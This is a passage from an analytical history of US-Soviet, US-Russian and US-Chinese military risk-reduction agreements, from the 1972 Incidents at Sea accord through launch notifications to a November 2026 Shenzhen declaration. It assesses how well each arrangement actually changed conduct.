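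The second round took place in Washington in May 1972. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed of the negotiation, two sessions of nine days each, to the naval staffs who conducted it as a practical discussion away from political attention. That is true of the sessions themselves, but Nixon's visit to Moscow that month gave both delegations a deadline and leaders who wanted something to sign. The two governments had announced the visit during the week of the first round, as an article from the U.S. Naval Institute notes, and the second round took place days before he left. Warner, by then secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May.

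The agreement is binding under international law, and its rules tell captains and pilots what to do in particular situations:

- Ships must keep well clear of each other and must not hinder the manoeuvres of the other side's formations.
- A ship that is shadowing another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision, and must not embarrass or endanger it.
- Ships must not get in the way of vessels that are launching aircraft, recovering them or taking on supplies at sea.
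- Ships must not simulate attacks on each other, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges.
- Ships in sight of one another must use agreed signals.
- Aircraft must approach ships and other aircraft with caution, and must not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.

A summary from the Federation of American Scientists lists three more procedures. Each side must announce actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, usually three to five days ahead. The two sides exchange information about incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and the navies meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

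The rules are specific enough for a captain to recognise most breaches from the bridge, and the procedures assign tasks to named people with known deadlines. Redden and Saunders find the 1998 US-China maritime agreement vaguer because it lacks detailed rules for ships.

The agreement's main gap was that it set no fixed minimum distance between the two sides' ships and aircraft. Soviet negotiators wanted one, but the US Navy refused and insisted on the ordinary international rules for avoiding collisions. A fixed distance would have made breaches easier to prove, but it would also have kept American ships and aircraft farther from whatever they were watching. Moscow gave way on the promise that the two sides could return to the question. They never settled it, and Russian officials raised it again in 2016 and 2017. In February 2017, a Russian attack aircraft passed within 200 yards of the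 destroyer USS *Porter* at 300 feet. Under the existing text, the two governments can argue over whether such a pass showed enough caution.

The agreement also barely covers submarines. Surface ships must signal when they are exercising with submerged submarines, but no rule applies when two submarines meet underwater. Submarines depend on concealment, so neither navy could follow a rule about keeping clear without revealing where its boats were. After the Cold War ended, American and Russian submarines collided in the Barents Sea in February 1992 and again in March 1993.

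### How the yearly reviews handled complaints

The first review opened in Washington in May 1973. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports that Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American side, told his delegation to take no interest in secrets and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right. An airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, and when Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev asked where it was, Weinel replied that his people had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people what an honest man Weinel was. The meeting also produced a protocol that extended the ban on mock attacks to merchant ships. Eleven other NATO members later signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union (European Leadership Network, *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*).

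The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 tested the arrangement. In April 1980 the United States sent the landing ship USS *Harlan County* to watch a Soviet anti-submarine exercise in the Barents Sea. The Navy counted six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April, protested to the Soviet naval attaché, and then reported two more incidents. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May, but he needed approval from the Office of the Secretary of Defense and did not get it. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, credits the reasoning of a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, who said that the review was the proper place to seek redress for violations and that postponing it could let Moscow claim the United States had broken the agreement. The meeting went ahead on time. The Soviet hosts kept pointing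 out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan, and the American delegates declined the lavish outings that usually went with the review.

The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, near Sakhalin Island. Soviet ships then interfered with American and Japanese vessels at the recovery site, and the United States protested through the agreement's procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled telling the Soviets that if the agreement meant anything they should stop, "and they did". At the 1984 review, another American admiral found the Soviet delegation eager to restore confidence.

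This is good evidence that the agreement held when relations were at their worst, but it comes from American officers looking back. Moscow may instead have stopped interfering because Soviet divers had secretly recovered the airliner's flight recorders that autumn, which left it with less to gain.

The Soviet navy had its own reason to protect the arrangement. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought the Americans saw it as a technical agreement, while Soviet naval officers valued it because it set their service apart. No other branch of the Soviet armed forces dealt directly with its American counterpart. The officers who would have to answer for any violation at the annual meetings therefore gained the most from continuing them.

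The reviews could do less where the two governments disagreed about the law itself. In 1988 American warships entered Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage, and Soviet warships bumped them. The 1972 agreement covers only the high seas, so the two governments needed separate talks and a 1989 joint statement on how to interpret the right of passage to deal with the dispute.

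### Whether incidents really fell

Pedrozo writes that two years after the agreement entered into force, incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40. These figures happen to match those of the two invented navies used earlier to explain baselines, and they need the same careful reading.

Pedrozo takes the figures from a 2009 article by a retired rear admiral, Eric McVadon, and cites no Navy records for them. He does not say what counted as an incident or which year had 100. Definitions seem to vary widely. Winkler's *Incidents at Sea* lists some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972, according to a review by Bogart, or about nine a year. Even if all of them had happened in the last five years, the average would be 50 a year, so Winkler must have used a stricter definition than whoever counted 100.

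The trend before 1972 is also in dispute. Redden and Saunders describe a marked drop in late 1968 and 1969, followed by a rise in 1970. Bouchard (1988), in *Use of Naval Force in Crises*, a dissertation based partly on interviews and letters from American admirals, finds instead that harassment remained a serious problem through 1969 and that incidents became somewhat less frequent and less severe from 1970 onward as relations improved. He cites the Jordanian crisis of September 1970, when the Soviet Mediterranean squadron grew from 52 to 72 ships and caused no incidents with American ones. If Bouchard is right, some of the later drop would have come without an agreement, whereas if Redden and Saunders are right, the agreement reversed a rise.

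Egypt's expulsion of its Soviet military advisers may also have reduced harassment in the Mediterranean. It took place in July 1972, two months after the signing, and the Soviet bombers that had flown over the American Sixth Fleet from Egyptian airfields left too. TIME's *The World: What the Russians Kept* noted that this ended the games of chicken between those bombers and American carrier pilots. But Bouchard reports that Soviet naval aircraft moved from Egypt to Syria, and that in October 1973 Soviet bombers were again watching the Sixth Fleet closely, this time without harassing it. The departure from Egypt may therefore explain a few quiet months, but it does not explain the later restraint.

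A fall in encounters cannot explain the change either, at least in the Mediterranean, where more ships were meeting as the most dangerous manoeuvres became much rarer. The Soviet squadron there had grown steadily since 1967 and usually had between 43 and 61 ships in 1972 and 1973.

American officials with little sympathy for the Soviet Union noticed the difference. John Lehman, President Ronald Reagan's secretary of the Navy, said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". He added that, after Soviet complaints, the US Navy had changed how its aircraft joined up with Soviet bombers. In 1985 he described incidents as far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The agreement therefore probably reduced dangerous conduct, but the claim that it cut incidents by 60 a year has no solid support.

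### October 1973: the naval rules and the duty to consult

The October 1973 war between Israel and a coalition led by Egypt and Syria tested both the American-Soviet naval agreement, then 17 months old, and the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had signed in Washington on 22 June.

When the Arab-Israeli war began on 6 October 1973, the Soviet Union had about 57 naval vessels in the Mediterranean and the United States had 48. By the end of the month, the Soviet Union had 95 and the United States about 60. Soviet warships followed the American carriers to supply targeting data, and some carried anti-ship missiles. American ships followed the Soviet ones, ready to destroy their launchers at the first sign of an attack. Bouchard calculates that the number of anti-ship missiles the Soviet squadron could fire in a first salvo rose from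 about 20 to about 80.

The American commander, Vice Admiral Daniel Murphy, invoked the naval agreement in a semaphore message, asking his Soviet counterpart to respect the rule against pointing guns and missiles at the other side's ships, according to The World's *The little-known US-Soviet confrontation during Yom Kippur War* (2012). No serious incident followed. Admiral Worth Bagley, who commanded American naval forces in Europe, called the Soviet posture "restrained and considerate". The agreement had helped improve relations at sea, which Bouchard considers an important reason why so many armed ships could manoeuvre around each other without colliding.

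But the danger of a deliberate attack was as great as ever. Murphy put the chance of a Soviet first strike at 40 percent. Yevgeni Semenov, chief of staff of the Soviet squadron, wrote in his diary that war seemed imminent. From 26 October to 3 November, the squadron used the American carriers as targets in an intensive exercise. The agreement forbids ships to aim their weapons at passing vessels, but it does not forbid them to stay within missile range for a week. The rules made it less likely that a collision or a threatening gesture would start a battle, but they did not affect whether either government would choose to start one.

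The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War was supposed to deal with that larger danger. In the spring of 1972, Brezhnev had proposed to Kissinger that the two powers promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other. American officials feared that such a promise would alarm their European allies, who relied on the threat of an American nuclear response. With help from British diplomats, they turned the draft into a set of general obligations. The preamble, in the copy published by the Federation of American Scientists (1973), refers to creating conditions that would reduce the danger of nuclear war anywhere in the world. Article II commits each side not to threaten or use force in circumstances that might endanger peace. Article IV requires the two powers to begin urgent consultations immediately if relations between them, or between one of them and another country, appear to involve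 a risk of nuclear conflict.

The Soviet Union began evacuating its civilians from Egypt and Syria by air on 3 October, three days before the war, but did not use the agreement to warn Washington. The most serious moment came on the night of 24 October, after Israeli forces had surrounded Egypt's Third Army. Brezhnev sent Nixon a message proposing that the two powers jointly send troops to enforce a ceasefire. If the United States refused, the message said, the Soviet Union would have to consider acting alone.

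At about 11:30 that night, American officials meeting at the White House decided to raise the alert level of US forces around the world to DEFCON 3, the highest used in peacetime. Participants later disagreed about the exact times, but Bouchard concludes that the worldwide order went out at 12:25 a.m. An hour later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered two more carriers to join the one already in the eastern Mediterranean. In a reply that reached the Soviet ambassador only towards dawn, Nixon told Brezhnev that unilateral action would violate Article II.

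American officials cited the agreement to accuse the Soviet Union after raising their own alert without consulting Moscow. According to Bouchard, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told his commanders that the alert's purpose was mainly political, and Kissinger used the carriers' movement to signal Moscow, which would notice it long before detecting the alert.

It is hard to find anything that either government did in October 1973 because of Article IV. The two governments did consult. Kissinger flew to Moscow on 20 October and settled the terms of a ceasefire there, and Brezhnev's message proposed joint action. But Johnson and Kosygin had also consulted, over the hotline, during the war of 1967, when no agreement obliged them to.

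The wording made the duty easy to avoid. Each government decides for itself whether a situation "appears" to involve a risk of nuclear conflict. The agreement does not specify who should contact whom, how soon "immediately" is, or whether a government may raise its alert level first. The two sides also set up no regular meeting where either could ask the other to explain its actions. The naval agreement, approved by the same leaders thirteen months earlier and also legally binding, had all of these things.

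### SALT I and limits that satellites could check

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) dealt with the nuclear weapons themselves. In 1967 Kosygin had angrily rejected an American suggestion that both countries forgo missile defences, saying that defence was moral. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, drawing on the historian Hal Brands, dates real negotiation from when the Soviet arsenal came close to matching the American one. The talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, and Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements on 26 May 1972.

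The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two missile defense sites, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles at about existing levels for five years. It entered into force in October 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America* (1972). The Aerospace Corporation history describes it as a holding action, meant to limit competition while the two sides negotiated a more lasting agreement.

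The test ban talks had broken down over how many inspectors could visit Soviet territory. SALT I needed no inspectors, because by 1972 each country had been photographing the other from space for about ten years. Negotiators chose to limit things that show up in photographs. A missile silo is a large hole that takes many months to build, a submarine has to leave its construction hall, and the radars for a missile defence system are the size of large buildings. Both SALT I agreements let each side rely on "national technical means of verification", which chiefly meant satellites, and prohibited interfering with these means or deliberately concealing things from them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature the same spring, had no comparable way for members to check on one another.

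The same choice limited what the agreements could achieve. A satellite can count silos but cannot see how many warheads the missile inside carries. The Interim Agreement therefore did not limit multiple warheads, and both countries went on to add thousands of them. The ABM Treaty was more restrictive, and both sides kept to its limit on the number of sites until the United States withdrew in 2002. How much each side gave up is uncertain, because missile defence was expensive and many scientists doubted that it would work. The Senate had approved the American system in 1969 by a single vote, and the United States shut down its only site in 1976, although the treaty allowed it to keep the site running.

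### The Standing Consultative Commission and the Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty also created the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in Geneva at least twice a year from 1973. Each government sent a commissioner with a small staff of diplomats, officers and technical experts. The commission worked in private, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. It could only ask questions, receive explanations and work out detailed procedures, such as how to dismantle a launcher so that a satellite could confirm the result. It had no power to inspect anything or rule on a complaint.

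In its first years this was often enough. The State Department gave Congress an account of the main complaints in February 1978. Four of them show the range:

- In 1973 American satellites photographed new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile fields. The Soviet side said they were launch control posts. The United States kept watching, and by 1977 it accepted the explanation.
- The United States suspected that Soviet crews were using an air defence radar to track missiles in flight, which the ABM Treaty forbade. American officials raised it early in 1975. The Soviet side denied any violation, but the activity stopped within weeks.
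- In early 1976 the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling old launchers that it had to scrap as new missile submarines entered service. It admitted the delay, finished the work by June, and agreed to begin no further submarine sea trials until then.
- The Soviet Union complained that shelters over American Minuteman silos hid them from its satellites. The United States said they protected construction work from the weather, but in 1977 it reduced their size by nearly half.

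The radar case resembles the naval reviews in that a private complaint let a government change its conduct without admitting to anything. Chayes and Chayes would expect this. Sceptics could answer that in all four cases the side that yielded gave up little.

The Krasnoyarsk radar was a more serious matter. The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, because a radar deep inside the country could also guide interceptors. In the summer of 1983, American satellites found a huge radar under construction near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

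The Reagan administration asked for a special session of the commission. Moscow refused, and at the regular session that autumn it repeated its explanation. The commission had no other step to take. In January 1984 Reagan publicly accused the Soviet Union of "almost certainly" violating the treaty, and a year later his administration dropped the words "almost certainly". Moscow responded by complaining about American radars in Greenland and Britain, and offered to halt its own construction if Washington gave up modernising them.

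The dispute ended because a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, changed his country's policy. He let American congressmen visit the site in September 1987 and stopped construction the following month. In October 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an open violation of the treaty, and the Soviet Union then dismantled it. Later Soviet accounts suggest that the military chose the site because building farther north would have cost much more. If so, officials had knowingly accepted a violation, and clarification in Geneva could not have resolved the dispute.

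The treaty was more than symbolic despite this episode. Its rule was specific enough, and the monitoring good enough, for the United States to identify the breach years before the radar could operate, and the radar never went into operation. But it took six years from detection, and a change in Soviet leadership, for the Soviet Union to admit the breach, and the commission contributed little.

### The arms transfer talks of 1977–1978

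Jimmy Carter became president in 1977 with a promise to reduce American arms exports. Other suppliers would not reduce theirs unless the Soviet Union did, so his administration proposed talks with Moscow. The first round of the Conventional Arms Transfer Talks took place in Washington in December 1977, the next two in Helsinki in May and July 1978, and the last in Mexico City that December.

By the end of the third round, the delegations had largely agreed on general guidelines for which buyers should be ineligible and which weapons deserved special restraint. They ran into trouble when they tried to apply these guidelines to particular regions. The United States proposed starting with Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. The Soviet Union was willing to discuss those, but also wanted to discuss West Asia, which included Iran and the Persian Gulf, and East Asia, which included China and South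 Korea.

These were regions where the United States had allies or hoped to gain them. Washington was about to establish full diplomatic relations with China, and the Shah of Iran, its largest arms customer, was losing control of his country. The White House ordered Leslie Gelb, the chief American delegate, not to discuss either region in Mexico City. Carter announced the agreement with China on 15 December, during the round. The delegations went home a few days later without setting a date for another.

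Each government had hoped to restrict arms sales in places where the other had more to lose. The naval rule against bumping, by contrast, protected American and Soviet ships alike in every ocean. Limits on arms exports would also have affected many countries outside the talks. Buyers could have turned to France or Britain, so the two governments could not have enforced a limit alone. The State Department officials who ran the negotiation wanted it to succeed, but the White House decided that relations with China and Iran mattered more.

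### The anti-satellite talks of 1978–1979

SALT I relied on satellites to check compliance and prohibited interference with them, but it did not prohibit weapons that could destroy them. The Soviet Union had such a weapon, a satellite that could manoeuvre close to its target in low orbit and explode, and had resumed testing it in 1976 after a pause of several years. Carter decided to propose negotiations while developing an American anti-satellite weapon, a small missile launched from a fighter aircraft.

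The delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern in January and February 1979, and in Vienna from April to June 1979. They made the most progress on a promise not to attack each other's satellites, but they disagreed about its scope. The United States wanted it to cover satellites that its allies owned or used. The Soviet Union did not want to protect other countries' satellites, particularly China's, and wanted to keep the right to act against a satellite being used for hostile acts.

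A ban also raised the problem of defining an anti-satellite weapon. Soviet negotiators argued that the American space shuttle, then under construction, could approach and seize a satellite, so it should count as a weapon. The United States rejected any limit on the shuttle. It wanted the Soviet Union to give up its existing interceptor, but the Soviet Union had little reason to scrap a working weapon in return for the United States giving up one it had not yet built. Compliance would also have been difficult to verify, because the Soviet interceptor flew on an ordinary type of rocket and satellites could not photograph a few interceptors stored indoors.

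The talks ended after the third round, in Vienna, but not over any single dispute. The two governments set no date for a fourth, partly because the Carter administration was busy trying to get the new SALT II treaty through the Senate. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside.

The talks may have affected conduct while they lasted. The Soviet Union tested its satellite interceptor in May 1978, just before the first round, and did not test it again for almost two years. But it had made no promise, and it had paused testing before without any negotiation. It next tested the interceptor on 18 April 1980, a week after Soviet ships began harassing the *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. The American navy took its complaint about the harassment to Moscow on 12 May, but there was no meeting at which to raise a complaint about the satellite test.

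## 1985–2026: launch notifications and the repeated statement that a nuclear war cannot be won

On 31 May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching any long-range ballistic missile. The agreement's preamble repeats Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's statement in Geneva in November 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia says it still sends the notices, and Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin repeated the statement in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. The notification rule requires officials to act every time their country tests such a missile, but a government can affirm the statement without doing anything differently.

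### How launch notices became a separate agreement

A missile test can look like the start of an attack. The agreements of the 1970s dealt with only part of this problem, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles). A 1971 agreement covered only missiles that would fly beyond the launching country's territory toward the other side. Warnings under the 1972 naval agreement did not have to mention missiles. SALT II would have added some launches from land but none from submarines.

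In November 1982, Reagan proposed advance notice of all long-range missile tests. A year later, a congressional group whose leaders included Senator John Warner, the former naval negotiator, proposed crisis centres in Washington and Moscow. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Soviet negotiators refused to consider such measures apart from a complete arms treaty. In December 1983, the Soviet negotiators stopped scheduling talks because of a dispute over missiles in Europe.

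At Geneva in 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to study the idea of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and in September 1987 their governments signed an agreement to set them up. By the next spring, negotiators on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) had drafted nearly identical rules on launch notices, but the treaty was far from finished. In mid-May 1988 the United States suggested taking these rules out of the treaty and signing them separately, according to a White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988). The foreign ministers signed them about two weeks later, while START took three more years.

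### What a launch notice contains

The 1988 agreement is binding and fits on about two pages. It requires each side to send the other three facts at least 24 hours ahead:

- The planned date, which then holds for four days. If the launch slips within that time or the sender cancels it, no further message is necessary.
- The launch area. For a submarine, it is enough to name a sea or a quarter of an ocean, so the notice does not reveal where the boat is.
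- The coordinates of the area where the warheads will come down. The sender decides how large to make it.

The agreement has no end date, and a party that wants to leave must give 12 months' written notice.

The messages pass between the two centres, one in the US State Department and the other in the Russian defence ministry. Translators and technical experts staff them around the clock. Unlike the hotline, the centres do not need a president or minister to approve or read each message. They also handle notices under many other arms agreements and, since 2013, messages about cyber incidents. On 11 September 2001, the United States used its centre to assure Moscow that the heightened readiness of its forces was not directed at Russia, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations analysis *From declaration to feasibility*.

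No public count of launch notices appears to exist, because the two governments keep most compliance information confidential. The State Department counted more than 25,000 messages under a later treaty, New START, by early 2023, but most of those reported the movement or condition of weapons. Alberque and colleagues find no reported disruption of the launch notices since 1988.

### What continued after New START

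New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). In February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, Putin suspended Russia's participation. Russia promised to respect the limits but stopped sending the United States information about its nuclear forces, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. In June, the United States stopped telling Russia where its missiles and launchers were and stopped sharing flight data from its missile tests, Reuters reported in *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (2023).

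New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Putin had offered the previous September to keep to its limits for another year, and Trump had told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied to Putin. Russia then said it would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. Christopher Yeaw, an American official, said he knew of no agreement to that effect, RFE/RL reported.

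| Arrangement | After February 2023 | After February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on warheads, missiles and bombers | Russia promised to respect them | No binding limit; Russia promises restraint on condition that the US does the same |
| Inspections and data exchange | None | None |
| New START notices about the location of weapons | Russia stopped, then the US | None |
| Launch notices under the 1988 agreement | Continued | Russia reports that it still sends them |

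The launch notices could continue because they had their own legal basis in a 1988 agreement. If the negotiators had left them in START, Putin's suspension of its successor, New START, would probably have stopped them too. The State Department wrote in 2025 that the 1988 agreement remained in force independently of New START, as did a 1989 agreement to give 14 days' notice of one major bomber exercise a year.

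In November 2024, Russia notified the United States before it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. American officials classed the Oreshnik as an intermediate-range missile, which the 1988 agreement does not cover. Moscow presumably wanted to make sure nobody mistook the launch for a nuclear attack. In December 2025, the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, said that both countries still gave notice of every planned long-range launch, according to TASS's *Russia, US notify each other on every ICBM launch*. On 12 May 2026, three months after New START expired, Russia tested its largest missile, the Sarmat. The Kremlin's spokesman answered "of course" when asked whether Moscow had told other countries in advance, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported.

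Most of this evidence comes from Russian officials, who have an interest in looking responsible. Alberque and colleagues infer that both sides still comply from the fact that neither has accused the other of stopping. The inference is reasonable here because American satellites detect the launch of any large missile, so the United States would know at once if Russia launched one without notice, and it has publicly accused Russia of breaking several other agreements.

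### Whether the notices change anything

A country that tests a missile has its own reasons to announce it, so some notices would probably go out without any agreement. China, which has had a notification agreement with Russia since 2009 but has none with the United States, offers a rough comparison. On 6 July 2026, it fired a missile from a submarine into the Pacific. AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026) reports a State Department official's complaint that China gave Washington only a few hours' warning and too little detail. New Zealand said Pacific nations had heard two hours before the launch, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US leads international concern after China test-fires missile into Pacific* (2026). China replied that it had informed the relevant countries in advance, and the United States asked it to accept a "regularized notification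 arrangement".

China sent a warning it was not obliged to send, so self-interest explains part of the practice. But it gave much less than the 24 hours' notice that Russia and the United States must give each other. This suggests the 1988 agreement secures earlier and fuller notice than governments would give voluntarily, although one comparison between countries with such different relationships to Washington cannot prove it.

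The agreement is nevertheless shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. It does not limit how many missiles a country builds or where it may aim them, and a country gives up almost nothing by complying. More ambitious plans failed. In 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American submarine missile. Norway had sent a warning, but it had not reached the radar crews. Partly in response, Washington and Moscow agreed in 2000 to open a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from their early-warning systems. A second agreement that year extended notices to shorter-range missiles and space rockets. The two governments never carried out either agreement. They disagreed about taxes and legal liability, and above all about American missile defences, which Russia wanted to limit.

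Governments can also abandon a duty that has become routine. The New START messages about weapons were as routine as the launch notices, and both governments stopped them within four months. Russia also began sending launch notices in 2004 under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary international code on ballistic missiles, but suspended them in 2008, complaining that the United States was not sending any. In 2010, the United States began encouraging Russia to resume. The Russian state outlet RT reported that in August 2026 Russia's foreign ministry dismissed a call by the United States and 40 other countries for all states to give at least a day's notice of long-range missile and space launches.

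The notices that lasted give each side something it wants from the other and reveal little of military value. Location data helps an enemy plan an attack, so it was an obvious thing to withhold during a confrontation. A country that withheld launch notices would also have put itself at risk, since the other side might misread its next test as an attack.

### The sentence in 1985 and 2022

The Geneva statement of 1985 came before some of the deepest arms cuts ever agreed. In December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700, more than two-thirds of them Soviet, and each side's inspectors had monitored the other's work. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, saying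 that Russia had built a missile that violated it.

The sentence probably did little to bring this about. Negotiators were already discussing these missiles in Geneva when the two leaders met. A second summit, at Reykjavik in October 1986, broke down because Gorbachev would not accept cuts unless Reagan restricted his missile defence programme. The treaty became possible in February 1987, when Gorbachev dropped that condition for intermediate-range missiles. He wanted to reduce the burden of the arms race on a failing economy, and would have wanted this regardless of the communiqué's wording.

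Still, Reagan's public statement in 1985 that a nuclear war could not be won was news. A few years earlier, Pentagon planners had written of "prevailing" in a nuclear war, and Soviet leaders had reason to wonder whether Reagan believed that was possible.

In June 2021, Presidents Biden, Putin and Xi each endorsed the statement that a nuclear war cannot be won, according to NTI's *Leadership Groups Call on China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom*. On 3 January 2022, the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) affirmed it together. According to the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), they also considered avoiding war with one another one of their foremost responsibilities, and said that nuclear weapons should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent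 war".

Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later. Within three days, Putin had ordered his nuclear forces onto a special alert. In a joint statement in Moscow on 21 March 2023, he and Xi repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won, TASS reported. During the same visit, Putin warned that Russia would respond if the West gave Ukraine weapons with "a nuclear component", by which he meant British depleted-uranium tank shells, according to BNR, Bulgaria's national radio. The joint statement also said that nuclear powers should not station nuclear weapons abroad, but four days later Putin announced that he would station some in Belarus.

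Stationing weapons in Belarus plainly contradicted the joint statement, but neither the invasion nor the threats contradicted the sentence that a nuclear war cannot be won. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the invasion did not start a war between nuclear powers. Moscow could also describe its threats as deterrence, since they were meant to keep NATO out of the war, and the 2022 statement expressly allows nuclear weapons to deter. Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, but it had many reasons not to, and there is no evidence that the 2022 statement was one of them.

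### Why the same words had different sequels

The 1985 and 2022 statements were both made while practical talks were under way, so such talks may not explain why the results differed. In the 1985 communiqué, the two governments also told experts to study risk reduction centres, and their delegations were already meeting to discuss missiles. In 2022, American and Russian officials had been holding a Strategic Stability Dialogue since the previous year to prepare for future arms control. It ended after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

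The bigger difference was between the policies the Soviet and Russian leaders were pursuing. Gorbachev wanted to reduce the confrontation, and a general statement of restraint suited that policy, which he then carried out through specific concessions. Putin had already massed troops around Ukraine when his government joined the 2022 statement. The sentence required neither man to change course, so both could sign it honestly.

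The launch notices went out under leaders who wanted better relations and under leaders who did not. That continuity is the main advantage of a routine duty over a declaration. Officials at the centres can carry out the duty without knowing their president's position, and the other side learns of any lapse within a day of the next launch. But the duty covers only what its text specifies, so Russia could notify Washington of the Oreshnik launch and then hit Dnipro with the missile.

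### Shenzhen, November 2026

The Shenzhen declaration repeats the statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and adds that the three countries "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It sets no date for the dialogue and does not mention negotiations on limits, which Trump had sought and China has consistently rejected. Putin said afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three governments would keep coordinating at working level. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear arsenals, as well as a separate understanding between Trump and Xi on military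 AI, Anews reported.

The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to say that a formal nuclear dialogue would begin, either with Washington alone or with China as well. But he said the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. About a week later, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said nobody had scheduled three-way consultations, though the foreign ministries could arrange further steps themselves, the Russian agency Bashinform reported.

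It is too early to call the declaration a failure. The Geneva summit of 1985 had also produced nothing concrete two weeks later, and the agreement on the risk reduction centres took 22 months. But American and Soviet delegations already had a negotiation to return to in 1985, while the three powers have none as of early December 2026.

ECFR's analysis suggests a launch-notification agreement between the United States, Russia and China as one of the more feasible next steps. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, but they don't have one with each other. Washington has also proposed launch notices among all five recognised nuclear powers, but had not won consensus by May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Alberque and colleagues think Beijing may fear that advance notice would help American intelligence watch its tests. They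 also think it worries that making encounters safer would encourage the United States to take more risks near China.

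## 1998–2024: military channels between the United States and China

The United States and China have no agreement on launch notices, but their armed forces have set up other formal channels since 1998. By 2015 they had a maritime consultation agreement, a telephone link between the two defence ministries, and two memoranda on military activities and on encounters at sea and in the air. China has at times cancelled or ignored these channels when relations were at their worst, and later returned to them. The maritime agreement, the oldest of these, is still in use. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that officers met under it in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026.

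### The maritime agreement of 1998

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), which both governments call the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, is mostly about meetings. It provides for an annual meeting of two or three days led by an admiral or general, working groups of specialists, and special meetings on particular concerns. Both sides must consent to each agenda item and each special meeting. A side that cannot attend must tell the other in writing, but has no deadline for doing so and need not give a reason.

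The 1998 agreement has the wording of a binding agreement, but neither navy promises in it to do anything differently at sea. The 1972 American-Soviet agreement required captains to keep clear and banned mock attacks, while the 1998 text only suggests topics that officers might discuss, such as how ships should communicate when they meet. According to an article republished by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, China long opposed an agreement on encounters because it implied an adversarial relationship like the one between Washington and Moscow. The two governments also disagree about the law. China objects to American surveillance close to its coast, and the United States insists that its ships and aircraft may operate anywhere outside territorial waters.

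### Twelve hours without an answer

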